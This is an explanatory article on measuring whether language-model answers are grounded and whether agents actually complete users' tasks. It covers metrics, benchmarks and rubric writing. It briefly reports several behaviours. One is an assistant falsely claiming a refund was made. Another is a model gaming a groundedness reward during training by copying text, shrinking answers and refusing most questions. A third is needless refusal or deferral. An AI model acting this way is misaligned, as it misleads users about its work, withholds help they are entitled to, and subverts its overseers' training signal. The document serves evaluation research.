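# Measuring whether a language model completed the user's task, as well as whether its answer is grounded

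## What it means for an answer to be grounded and for a task to be completed

Groundedness is the degree to which the sources a language model received or cites support the claims in its answer. Many authors call this faithfulness. Task completion is whether the model delivered or did what the user asked for, judged by stated criteria.

An evaluator measures groundedness by comparing an answer with documents, and task completion by comparing an outcome with the user's request. Every sentence of an answer can therefore follow its sources and the answer can still fail to solve the user's problem.

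### The systems and their graders

Groundedness matters most for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes RAG as a two-step process. The system first searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question, then passes them and the question to a language model, which writes an answer from both. A model that works from memory alone may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure court case, whereas a RAG system looks the case up. A RAG system can still make errors, because the search may return the wrong document or the model may misread the right one.

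An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as databases, browsers or a command line. It chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, continuing until it reports back. An agent can change something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a bank balance, so its closing message is only part of the evidence about what happened. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) therefore recommends that tests of agents cover the whole sequence of steps, the success rate of each tool and any irreversible action.

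Evaluators often use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. The judge receives the request, the answer, scoring instructions and usually the sources. The scores depend partly on which model is the judge, as Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) point out in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*.

### Six properties that can come apart

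Suppose a library member asks the library's assistant what time the building closes today and asks it to renew a novel. The assistant can read the library's web pages and renew loans.

An answer has *groundedness* if the sources support its claims, as when an assistant replies that the library closes at eight and the opening-hours page gives that time. *Correctness* is whether the claims are true, regardless of the sources. The assistant's answer is grounded but incorrect if the library moved its closing time to six last week and nobody updated the page. If the model had guessed six, its answer would be correct but not grounded, because no source supports it.

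*Relevance* is whether the answer addresses the user's question. If a library member asks when the library closes, a reply that it opens at nine is irrelevant, even if it is true and well sourced. *Completeness* is whether the answer addresses every part of the request. If the member also asks about a novel, a reply that gives only the correct closing time is relevant but incomplete.

*Task completion* requires the assistant to do what the user asked, not just address every part of the message. If the assistant gives the closing time and explains how members renew loans from their account page, its reply covers both parts of the message, but the loan is still due tomorrow. *User satisfaction* is how the user feels about the result. A member may be annoyed at having to type a card number three times, even though the assistant renewed the novel. A member may also leave satisfied because the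 assistant falsely reported a renewal, and discover the error only when the library charges a fine.

Groundedness cannot stand in for the other properties because of how it is usually computed. An evaluator splits the answer into separate claims and divides the number that the sources support by the total. In Commey's worked example, a user asks for the side effects of aspirin, and the answer makes four claims. The retrieved text supports the three about stomach irritation, bleeding and kidney function, but not the fourth, that aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks in some patients, so the score is 75%. The unsupported claim is true, but it does not belong in a list of side effects because it describes a benefit. If the answer had mentioned only stomach irritation, it would have scored 100% despite leaving out the bleeding and kidney problems, because the calculation includes only the claims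 that the answer makes.

Terms vary between fields and products, and "grounded" varies most. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it adheres to the documents the system received, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter legal sense, in which the cited authority must govern the question. If a tool retrieves and accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction, a computer scientist would call the answer grounded, but they call it "misgrounded". They label an answer "incomplete" when the tool refuses or gives no citation for its key claims, not when it leaves part of the request unanswered. An answer that addresses only part of the question counts as correct in their scheme, and as accurate if its citations are sound.

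Some products define correctness more narrowly. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, documentation for a tool that tunes RAG systems, defines it as a match with the expected answers in the test data, so the score is only as good as those answers. The tool also scores whether the answer draws on the retrieved documents and whether those documents are relevant to the question. None of the three scores measures whether an assistant that promised a renewal actually made it.

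### Three requests

The gap between a grounded answer and a finished job takes a different form in different kinds of work. Three invented requests illustrate it.

A shop charges a customer's card twice for one order, and she asks its assistant for her money back. The assistant replies that duplicate charges qualify for a refund, and that refunds reach the original card within five to ten working days. Both statements come from the shop's help pages, so the answer is grounded. But the assistant has not issued a refund or passed the case to anyone who could, so the task is not completed.

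An employee asks whether unused leave carries over after parental leave. The assistant answers that staff may carry over up to five days and must use them by the end of March. The handbook does state this general rule, but a separate paragraph lets people returning from parental leave keep all the days they could not take. The assistant has answered a question about staff in general instead of the one the employee asked, and if she trusts the answer, she may give up leave that she is owed.

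A manager asks why third-quarter revenue fell. The assistant reports that revenue fell by 8%, from $50 million to $46 million, and that $3 million of the decline came from the northern region. Every figure matches the accounts, but the answer doesn't explain the decline. The manager still cannot tell whether the company lost customers, cut prices or merely booked some sales a month late.

The employee is the least likely of the three to notice the failure, because the response she received looks exactly like the answer to her question. The customer will see that no money has arrived, and the manager will probably see that the response doesn't explain why.

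### The four combinations

Crossing the two measurements gives four possible results for each request.

| | Customer charged twice | Employee asking about leave | Manager asking about revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and completed | The agent refunds the duplicate charge and reports the amount in the payment record. | The answer applies the parental-leave rule and cites the paragraph. | The answer traces the fall to two lost contracts and shows the figures. |
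| Grounded, not completed | The answer describes the refund policy; no money moves. | The answer gives the general carry-over rule. | The answer restates the fall and splits it by region. |
| Completed, not grounded | The agent makes the refund but promises the money within a day, which no source supports. | The answer is right but cites a page on sick leave. | The answer names the true cause, which appears in none of the retrieved documents. |
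| Neither | The assistant reports a refund; the payment record shows none. | The answer invents a rule, and the rule is wrong. | The answer blames a price rise that never happened. |

An evaluator needs to measure both groundedness and completion to tell the first three rows apart, because the first and second have the same result for groundedness, and the first and third have the same result for completion. The customer's entry in the last row is a false success, which is a report that the task is done when the records or files show otherwise.

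How clearly groundedness can be separated from completion depends on the request. A refund is an action, and the customer receives the money whether or not the accompanying message is right about the timing. The employee and the manager need the answer itself, so completion depends partly on the answer's quality, and the two measurements, though distinct, are not independent. For example, a manager who has to defend an explanation before a board needs evidence that she can show. If the success criteria, the conditions written before the system runs that an acceptable outcome must meet, include such evidence, then an unsupported explanation fails on both groundedness and completion, even when it is true.

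Some answers in the second row are also the right ones. If the handbook had no rule on parental leave, the best reply would be that the sources do not cover the matter and that the personnel department must decide. Justified non-completion is a refusal, a handover or a statement that the sources lack the answer, when that is the right outcome for the request. A count of completed tasks would class it as a failure. Commey treats refusal as two-sided because a system can fail by answering requests it should decline or by declining requests it should answer.

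### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of systems that search collections of documents, faced a similar problem decades before language models. Their central term, relevance, had more than one meaning. Saracevic (2007) credits Brian Vickery with being the first to distinguish, in 1959, between relevance to a subject and relevance to a user. A paper on the right subject may be of no use to a reader who already knows its contents or cannot understand it.

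William Cooper strictly defined subject relevance in 1971, as Mizzaro (1997) recounts in *Relevance*, a history of the idea. Under his definition, a sentence is logically relevant to a yes-or-no question if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the answer follows. Two years later, Cooper argued that evaluators should instead measure utility, which also depends on factors such as a document's accuracy, credibility and recency. *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (1973) proposes that the user's own estimate of the output's worth would be a near-ideal measure if anyone could quantify it properly. Cooper conceded that his procedure for quantifying it was impractical and outlined compromises.

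In *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976), Dagobert Soergel argued that utility should be measured by how much better the user performs the task, and that satisfaction is a poor substitute. Cooper held that recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, was not by itself a meaningful measure of performance. Soergel replied that, judged by the task, recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others. Someone who wants a telephone number needs only one good page, while a lawyer looking for contrary precedents needs to find them all.

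Other researchers doubted that usefulness was measurable at all. By Mizzaro's account, Robert Fairthorne argued in 1963 that evaluators should consider only the words of the document and the request, since any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. This is a fair objection to judging usefulness by impression, but written success criteria address it by fixing the point of view in advance. Measures that stay close to the documents, meanwhile, may not track success. When Louise Su compared 20 measures of real searches in the early 1990s, seven correlated with overall success as the users judged it, but precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, did not. Because the users judged success themselves, her result bears on satisfaction at least as much as on completion.

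In 2007, Saracevic listed five kinds of relevance, three of which resemble criteria used to evaluate language models. Topical relevance concerns whether a document is about the subject of the query, situational relevance concerns whether it is useful for the task at hand, and affective relevance concerns the user's goals and feelings, with satisfaction among its criteria. Groundedness is not on the list because when a search engine only returns documents, its output contains no claims of its own. A grader can assess groundedness, like topical relevance, from texts alone, without knowing what the user was trying to do.

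Research on spoken dialogue systems drew the line between task success and satisfaction in numbers. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, described a framework that scores success against a key and takes satisfaction from a survey. In their example of a train timetable service, the key for one call holds four values: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. The evaluator compares the values exchanged in each call with the key, and corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

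κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. With P(A) at 0.795 and P(E) at 0.079, κ is 0.777.

The paper then uses invented data for sixteen callers to illustrate how an evaluator can combine task success, satisfaction and the effort the conversation took into one performance score. System A, which checked every detail with the caller, had higher average success than System B (0.83 against 0.66). But its callers were less satisfied (2 against 3.5, on ratings that ran from 1 to 6), and their calls took far more turns to complete and repair. The combined score, with weights fitted to predict satisfaction, put System B ahead, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Someone who saw only that score would not know that System A got more of the journeys right.

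Results were less stark when *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) applied PARADISE to TOOT, a working telephone service for train times. Speech recognition accuracy contributed most to user satisfaction, followed by task success. Task completion evidently affects satisfaction, but so do other factors, and a satisfaction survey cannot separate them. PARADISE was still widely used as a baseline more than two decades later, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

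The measure of success that Walker and colleagues proposed in 1997 doesn't check whether the system carried out the request, a limit that matters more now than it did then. They extended the timetable example to callers who want to reserve a seat by adding a fifth value to the key, the type of request. A call scores full marks when the system has correctly understood "reserve", even if nobody reserved the seat.

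## How a fully grounded answer can fail the user

As in the aspirin example, the usual groundedness score counts only the claims that an answer makes:

groundedness = supported claims / claims made

Suppose a question calls for ten facts, all of which are in the sources. An answer that gives nine of them and adds one unsupported claim has a groundedness score of 0.9, because the sources support nine of its ten claims. An evasive answer that gives only one of the ten facts scores 1.0.

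To register omissions, an evaluator needs a second ratio, recall, which here is the share of the needed facts that the answer states. The full answer has a recall of 0.9 and the evasive one 0.1. Researchers often call the groundedness ratio precision, and combine it with recall in a harmonic mean known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On F1 the full answer scores 0.9 and the evasive one 0.18.

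### How much grounded answers leave out

To calculate recall, an evaluator must know which facts were needed, and for most questions nobody has a complete list. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 races, where a program can use timing data to derive every fact relevant to a decision, such as the laps on which a driver stopped and the tyres fitted. Six models explained racing decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the highest precision (0.887, against 0.886 for gpt-5.5), but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision (0.815) but the highest F1 score. In English, grok-4.3 stated 84% of the facts and had the highest F1 score, so how much a model left out also depended on the language.

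Asking for a complete answer did not solve the problem. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Omissions were also common in ordinary question answering. *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The retrieved text supported between 88% and 96% of the claims in the systems' answers, but those answers contained only 44% to 53% of the claims in the reference answers. In the best system, the search found 84% of the reference claims and the language model used about 60% of those, so most of the loss happened when the model wrote the answer. The models date from 2024, so these percentages are probably out of date, but they show how far groundedness and completeness can diverge.

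Where no reference answer exists, evaluators can approximate one. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, have a model judge split the question into aspects and calculate the share that the answer addresses. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes a method in which a language model identifies the missing facts directly. Splitting the question can overlook facts that a good answer needs because, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out, an open-ended question often does not specify them all. For example, a user who doesn't know that a rule has an exception will not ask about it.

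Brevity can also distort comparisons between systems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise, 50 neutral and 50 verbose answers. The concise answers had the highest raw groundedness, at least partly because they said less. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with verbose answers scoring 0.82, neutral ones 0.79 and concise ones 0.71.

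How refusals are scored depends on the software. DeepEval, a package for testing language models, defines faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the sources. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system that received no documents scored 0.978 on this measure, higher than any system that received them, because there was nothing to contradict. RAGAS, another widely used package, can make the opposite error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, found that RAGAS counted the statement "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. It gave all 20 hand-labelled answers in the pilot less than full marks, including five in which the author had found nothing unsupported.

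### Seven kinds of failure

Grounded answers can fail in several ways, and recall detects only some of them. In the invented examples below, a travel insurer's assistant can read a customer's policy and open claims. None of its replies contradicts the policy or adds anything to it.

| Failure | What the customer asks for | What the assistant replies | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The documents she must send with a cancellation claim | That she must send supporting documents | The names of the documents |
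| Omission | The same list of documents | That she must send a doctor's note | The booking receipt, which the policy also requires |
| Answering a nearby question | Whether she can claim if her daughter falls ill | That she can claim if she falls ill herself | The rule for family members |
| Stating a rule without applying it | Whether she can still claim on 10 July for a trip she cancelled on 3 May | That customers must claim within 60 days of cancelling | The answer, which is that she is eight days late |
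| Describing an action instead of taking it | A new claim | That customers can open claims from their account page | An open claim |
| Needless refusal or deferral | Whether her policy covers skiing | That she should ask the claims team | The answer, which is in her policy |
| Unusable form | A spreadsheet of her past claims for her accountant | A paragraph with every date and amount correct | A file that the accountant can use |

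Recall penalises vagueness and omission, since both leave needed facts unstated. Murugaraj and colleagues tested a deliberately flawed answer that shows how a groundedness score can miss vagueness. The question asked for a comparison, and the answer was "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". RAGAS gave it 1.0 for faithfulness, while RAGVUE gave it zero for completeness. RAGVUE's stricter faithfulness check also gave it zero, so the two tools also disagreed about whether the answer was grounded.

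A grader has to compare an answer with the request to detect that it addresses a related but different question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case from training a model. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

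A groundedness score can even penalise an assistant for applying a rule. The policy gives the 60-day limit but does not mention this customer or her dates, so it does not tell her what she needs to know, that she is eight days late. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, RAGAS counted advice and arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported. By that standard, an assistant that worked out the answer could score lower than one that only quoted the rule.

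Only the insurer's records can show whether the assistant opened the claim. Whether the accountant can use the file also needs a separate check, because the figures can be complete and correct but in a format that nobody can import.

### GroUSE's failure modes

In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) gave another list of seven failures in systems that answer questions from documents and cite them. They defined a measure for each failure and checked whether earlier evaluation frameworks covered it. RAGAS, one of those frameworks, covered two.

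| GroUSE failure mode | GroUSE measure | Covered by RAGAS |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains irrelevant information | Answer relevancy | Yes |
| The documents lack the answer, but the model answers anyway | Negative rejection | No |
| The answer misses relevant information in the documents | Completeness | No |
| The model wrongly claims that the documents lack the answer | Positive acceptance | No |
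| The model rightly says that it cannot answer, then adds unrelated information | Usefulness | No |
| The fact is right, but its citation is missing or wrong | Faithfulness | No |
| The answer distorts a document or makes an unsupported claim | Faithfulness | Yes |

GroUSE tests graders with 144 cases, each containing a question, some documents, an answer and the scores a good grader should give. The cases come in nine sets of 16, and those in each set share a question but differ slightly in their documents or answer. A typical case removes one relevant fact from an otherwise good answer, and the grader passes if it lowers the completeness score without changing the relevancy or faithfulness scores.

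Completeness was the hardest of the six measures for both GPT-4, the best grader, and human graders. GPT-4 agreed with the expected completeness score in 89% of cases, and humans in 92%. A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one because nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

GroUSE directly covers omission and needless refusal, and its completeness and relevancy measures should detect most answers that are vague or that address a related question instead of the user's. Its cases end with a written answer, so it was not built for the insurance customer who wants a claim opened or a spreadsheet for her accountant.

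### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard run by Google, tries to keep evasive answers from scoring well by disqualifying them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 860 public and 859 private prompts, all written by people. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), an instruction to use only that document, and a request that calls for a long answer, such as a summary or a comparison.

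Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each response for grounding. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support, and the score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over the judges. This all-or-nothing rule favours short answers more strongly than the claim ratio does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim passes 95% of the time, but one with twenty claims passes 36% of the time.

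The same three models therefore also judge whether each response is eligible, meaning that it sufficiently addresses the request. If all three find major problems, the leaderboard counts the response as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. The paper gives three examples of ineligible answers:

- A user wants the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."
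- A user wants the main causes of the Great Depression. The answer calls it "a difficult time in history with many causes and effects".
- A user wants the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The answer is that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%. In their tables, the nine models' average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9, moving from first place to second behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The margins of error were almost two points, so the results do not establish which model was better.

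The fall may be small because the judges missed most of the unresponsive answers. The researchers tested the judges on 450 responses whose eligibility they already knew. With the prompts that the researchers chose for the leaderboard, the error rates were high:

| Judge | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% | 67.1% |
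| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% | 69.6% |

The paper does not state whether "positive" means eligible or ineligible, but it probably means ineligible. Judging by the figures, positives make up a third of the sample, or 150 responses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, 94 errors among 150 positives and 49 among 300 negatives give exactly the reported accuracy. If the positives were the eligible responses, the three judges would have unanimously rejected at least 26 of 150 good answers, or 17%, and disqualification would probably have lowered the leaderboard scores much more than it did.

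On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 56 of the 150 ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 39 and GPT-4o caught 29. Since disqualification requires a unanimous verdict, the three could have disqualified at most 29 of them, or 19%. A rule that let any one judge disqualify a response would have removed at least 56, along with at least 49 of the 300 eligible ones. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst responses. That is defensible for a grounding benchmark, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a model did what users asked.

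*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 in December 2025. Version 2 keeps the prompts and the purpose of the eligibility rule, but replaces the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revises the instructions for judging grounding. The researchers tested the new judges' grounding verdicts against human ratings of 320 responses. They reported no new test of the eligibility verdicts, so it is unclear whether the weakness in version 1 persists. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in the paper, at 74.2, but this score is not comparable with those from version 1 because the judges changed.

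The same paper tests for omissions more directly in FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark which are essential. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test on 68% of questions and the contradiction test on 59%, but passed both on only 47%. GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also covered the essential facts less often, a difference that an overall score alone would not show.

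### What happens when groundedness is the training target

Evasion becomes a bigger problem when developers use a groundedness score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If short or empty answers score well, the model will learn to write them.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table gives their results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" when the question is about that song. The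 last column shows how well the answers matched the expected ones.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Groundedness reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
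| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

In every run, groundedness rose while the match with the expected answers fell. The safeguards changed how the model evaded questions but did not stop the evasion. With the penalty for copying, the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

Copying pays because a sentence taken word for word from a passage is almost certain to have that passage's support. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and original sentences that have support, the reward is:

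R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of original ones lacked support, so s_c is 0.981 and s_a is 0.878. At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its score from 0.878 to 0.981 without becoming any more reliable in the sentences it writes itself.

Pham and colleagues designed a reward, Authored-Sentence Credit, to prevent these shortcuts. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, if it says more than the question does, and if the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method reduced the error rate in the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the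 number of those sentences that were supported by a median of 46%. However, two model judges rated the resulting answers as only about equal overall to the untrained models' answers.

Training for correctness has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make claims that web searches confirmed, and had a judge compare its answers with those of the original model. When they rewarded only the share of correct claims, that share rose from 45% to 70%, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims raised the share to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. When they rewarded both correctness and answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, 68% of claims were correct and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of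 the time.

When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, this model's average number of correct facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 30, whereas Qwen3.5-9B gave fewer facts. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues divided the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single correct claim therefore earns 1/2, or 0.5, while one with nine correct claims out of ten earns 9/11, or 0.82. Adding one reverses the order of the evasive and full answers from the start of this section. It does not keep the claims relevant, which fits the way this model failed.

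Other researchers have also tried to preserve content. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training, and adds rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the required level of accuracy. Its training examples remove only as many low-confidence details as that level requires, so the model learns to keep the rest. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested. It therefore improved the trade-off between accuracy and content but did not guarantee accuracy.

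### When a short, safe answer is enough

A short answer isn't necessarily evasive. Someone who asks when the library closes needs one fact, and a longer reply would make it harder to find. One type of test in GroUSE pairs detailed documents with a concise answer that gives the key points, and a grader passes only if it awards that answer full marks for completeness. A recall score that counted every relevant detail in the documents would fail this test.

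The experiments by Chen and colleagues also show that more facts can make an answer worse. When they rewarded their model for detail, its answers contained 63% more correct facts, but the judge rated the answers lower.

Caution is also useful when the model's knowledge or sources are insufficient. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that a model trained to be more factual wrote vaguer biographies, but argued that vagueness is not necessarily bad, since the model can make fewer errors without refusing to answer. A reader may well prefer "in the early 1920s" to an exact year that is wrong. The same phrase would be a failure if the sources gave the exact year and the reader needed it for a form.

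These are good reasons not to reward length or the number of facts, but omissions still matter, because a short answer can leave out something essential. Suppose a nurse asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, and the guidelines give one limit for most patients and a lower one for patients with kidney disease. Both limits fit in a sentence. A reply with only the general limit is short and fully grounded, but it could lead the nurse to give patients with kidney disease an overdose. To catch that omission, an evaluator has to know that the lower limit is essential, even though the nurse did not ask about kidney disease.

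## Writing success criteria for a request

Success criteria record in advance what is essential, such as the lower dose limit the nurse needed. An evaluator who writes them after the system has run can easily fit them to its output without noticing.

The simplest criterion is a match with a reference answer. This works for a question about opening hours, but many everyday requests have more than one good outcome. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a bag for under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, and the options change as shops change their prices. Matching against a fixed answer would mark most good recommendations as wrong, and would still mark the reference bag as right after it had sold out.

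Their benchmark therefore sets the standard that an outcome must meet without specifying the outcome. It has 77 tasks, written by people, in eight areas that include shopping, travel, research and health, and agents carry them out on the live web. Each task has 7.6 success criteria on average. Writing these criteria took a lot of work, since at least three people had to agree on every step. Where only one answer is right, a reference answer takes less work, and a program can check it.

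### The procedure

The seven steps below build on Huang and colleagues' method. They use this invented request as an example: "Plan a trip to Lisbon for my mother and me, flying from Manchester on Friday 12 March and back on Sunday 14 March. We have £900 in all. She uses a wheelchair. Don't book anything yet."

1. State the goal behind the request, in one sentence about what the user will be able to do afterwards. Here, two people should be able to book the plan as it stands and make the trip without meeting an obstacle that the wheelchair cannot pass. This sentence helps to settle later which omissions matter.

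2. List the explicit requirements. The Lisbon request gives the dates, the airport, the budget and the instruction not to book. Each criterion should test one thing, so that a failure shows what went wrong, and should describe the outcome instead of the method. One EverydayBench task asks for one to three studio flats to rent. A criterion for it is that every monthly cost and move-in payment is correct when recalculated and stays under the user's limit, which many different flats could satisfy.

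3. Add the requirements that a reasonable user would expect without stating them. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, in another example from the benchmark, needs advice on preparing for cold weather. The Lisbon travellers need a hotel room that the mother can enter and a bathroom that she can use.

4. Decide which non-completions are justified. There may be no suitable trip for £900. The best outcome is then a statement to that effect, with the cheapest trip that meets every other requirement and its price. Without a written rule, a grader who sees a plan for £1,040 will probably mark it as a failure.

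5. Assign each criterion to a program, a source check or a judgement. In EverydayBench, programs check arithmetic, agreement between fields and the structure of files. Source checks compare the agent's factual claims with the web pages it cites, as those pages stand at the time of grading. If a page will not load, the claim counts as unverified, not as false. A model judge assesses the remaining qualities, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs.

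6. Write scoring anchors and weights. An anchor describes what an output must look like to earn a particular score. The EverydayBench curators grouped the criteria for each task into components, 4.3 on average, which the judge scores from 1 to 5. They wrote anchors for three of the scores: 1 for a component that is missing or mostly unsatisfied, 3 for partial fulfilment and 5 for full fulfilment. Weights reflect each component's importance. A criterion whose failure would defeat the goal should be a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if it fails.

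7. Test the criteria on good and bad outputs. The curators revised theirs until valid alternatives passed and known failures lost points. For Lisbon, the test set could contain two good plans with different hotels, an honest report that £900 is too little, a plan with a wrong total, and a plan with a hotel room up a flight of stairs. If the plan with the stairs passes, the criteria need more work.

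### A rubric for the Lisbon trip

Following these steps might produce the rubric below.

| | Success criterion | Stated or implied | Checked by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flights leave Manchester on 12 March and return on 14 March | Stated | Program | 15 |
| 2 | The costs of flights, hotel and transfers add up correctly and come to no more than £900 | Stated | Program | 20 |
| 3 | The cited pages show every price and time in the plan | Implied | Source check | 15 |
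| 4 | The hotel has a step-free room with an accessible bathroom, free on both nights | Implied | Source check | Gate |
| 5 | The transfer between airport and hotel can carry the wheelchair | Implied | Source check | 20 |
| 6 | The plan explains how, and by when, to ask the airline for wheelchair assistance | Implied | Source check | 10 |
| 7 | The agent books nothing and pays for nothing | Stated | Program | Gate |
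| 8 | Each day's outings suit both travellers | Implied | Judgement | 20 |

A plan passes if it clears both gates and earns at least 85 of the 100 points. The first six criteria and the seventh have yes-or-no answers. The eighth needs anchors:

- Score 1 (no points): the plan lists sights without regard to the wheelchair or to opening times.
- Score 3 (10 points): the sights are accessible and open, but the plan does not work out how to get from one to the next.
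- Score 5 (20 points): the sights are accessible and open, the wheelchair can make every journey between them, and the days leave time to rest.

Scores of 2 and 4 earn 5 and 15 points.

Criterion 4 is a gate because an unsuitable hotel defeats the purpose of the trip, and replacing it could put the trip over budget. An unsuitable transfer loses 20 points, which is enough to fail the plan, but the travellers could probably fix it by ordering a different taxi. Criterion 3 is a groundedness check, and it belongs in a completion rubric because the user cannot budget with prices that nobody can find, but it is only one of the eight criteria.

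### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Suppose two agents each meet seven of the eight criteria, with full marks for the outings. Plan A puts the mother in a room up a flight of stairs. Plan B is sound, but the page it cites for a taxi fare does not show the fare.

| Scoring rule | Plan A: stairs to the room | Plan B: unsupported taxi fare |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight criteria | 87.5% | 87.5% |
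| All eight criteria required | Fail | Fail |
| Gates and points | 0, fail | 85, pass |

The average score is the same for a trip that the mother cannot make and one that needs a phone call about a taxi. Both pass if the pass mark is 85%, and both fail if every criterion must be met, so neither rule separates them.

The argument for requiring an answer to meet every criterion is that users often cannot use a result that is only mostly complete. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must learn from unfamiliar material supplied with the request. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task, and the model judge was told to give an answer zero unless it fully met every one. Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

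Newer models have since replaced those ten, but the scoring rule still matters because each extra criterion makes a pass less likely, as with the claims in FACTS Grounding. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 17 only about 17% of the time. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even if its answers are mostly right, and whoever writes the criteria can lower the rate further by splitting one criterion into three.

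A single criterion can also cause most of the failures. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks and required them to meet every criterion. In one task, the user wanted a short note recommending a restaurant for that evening and naming "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because the agent did not name the required sources.

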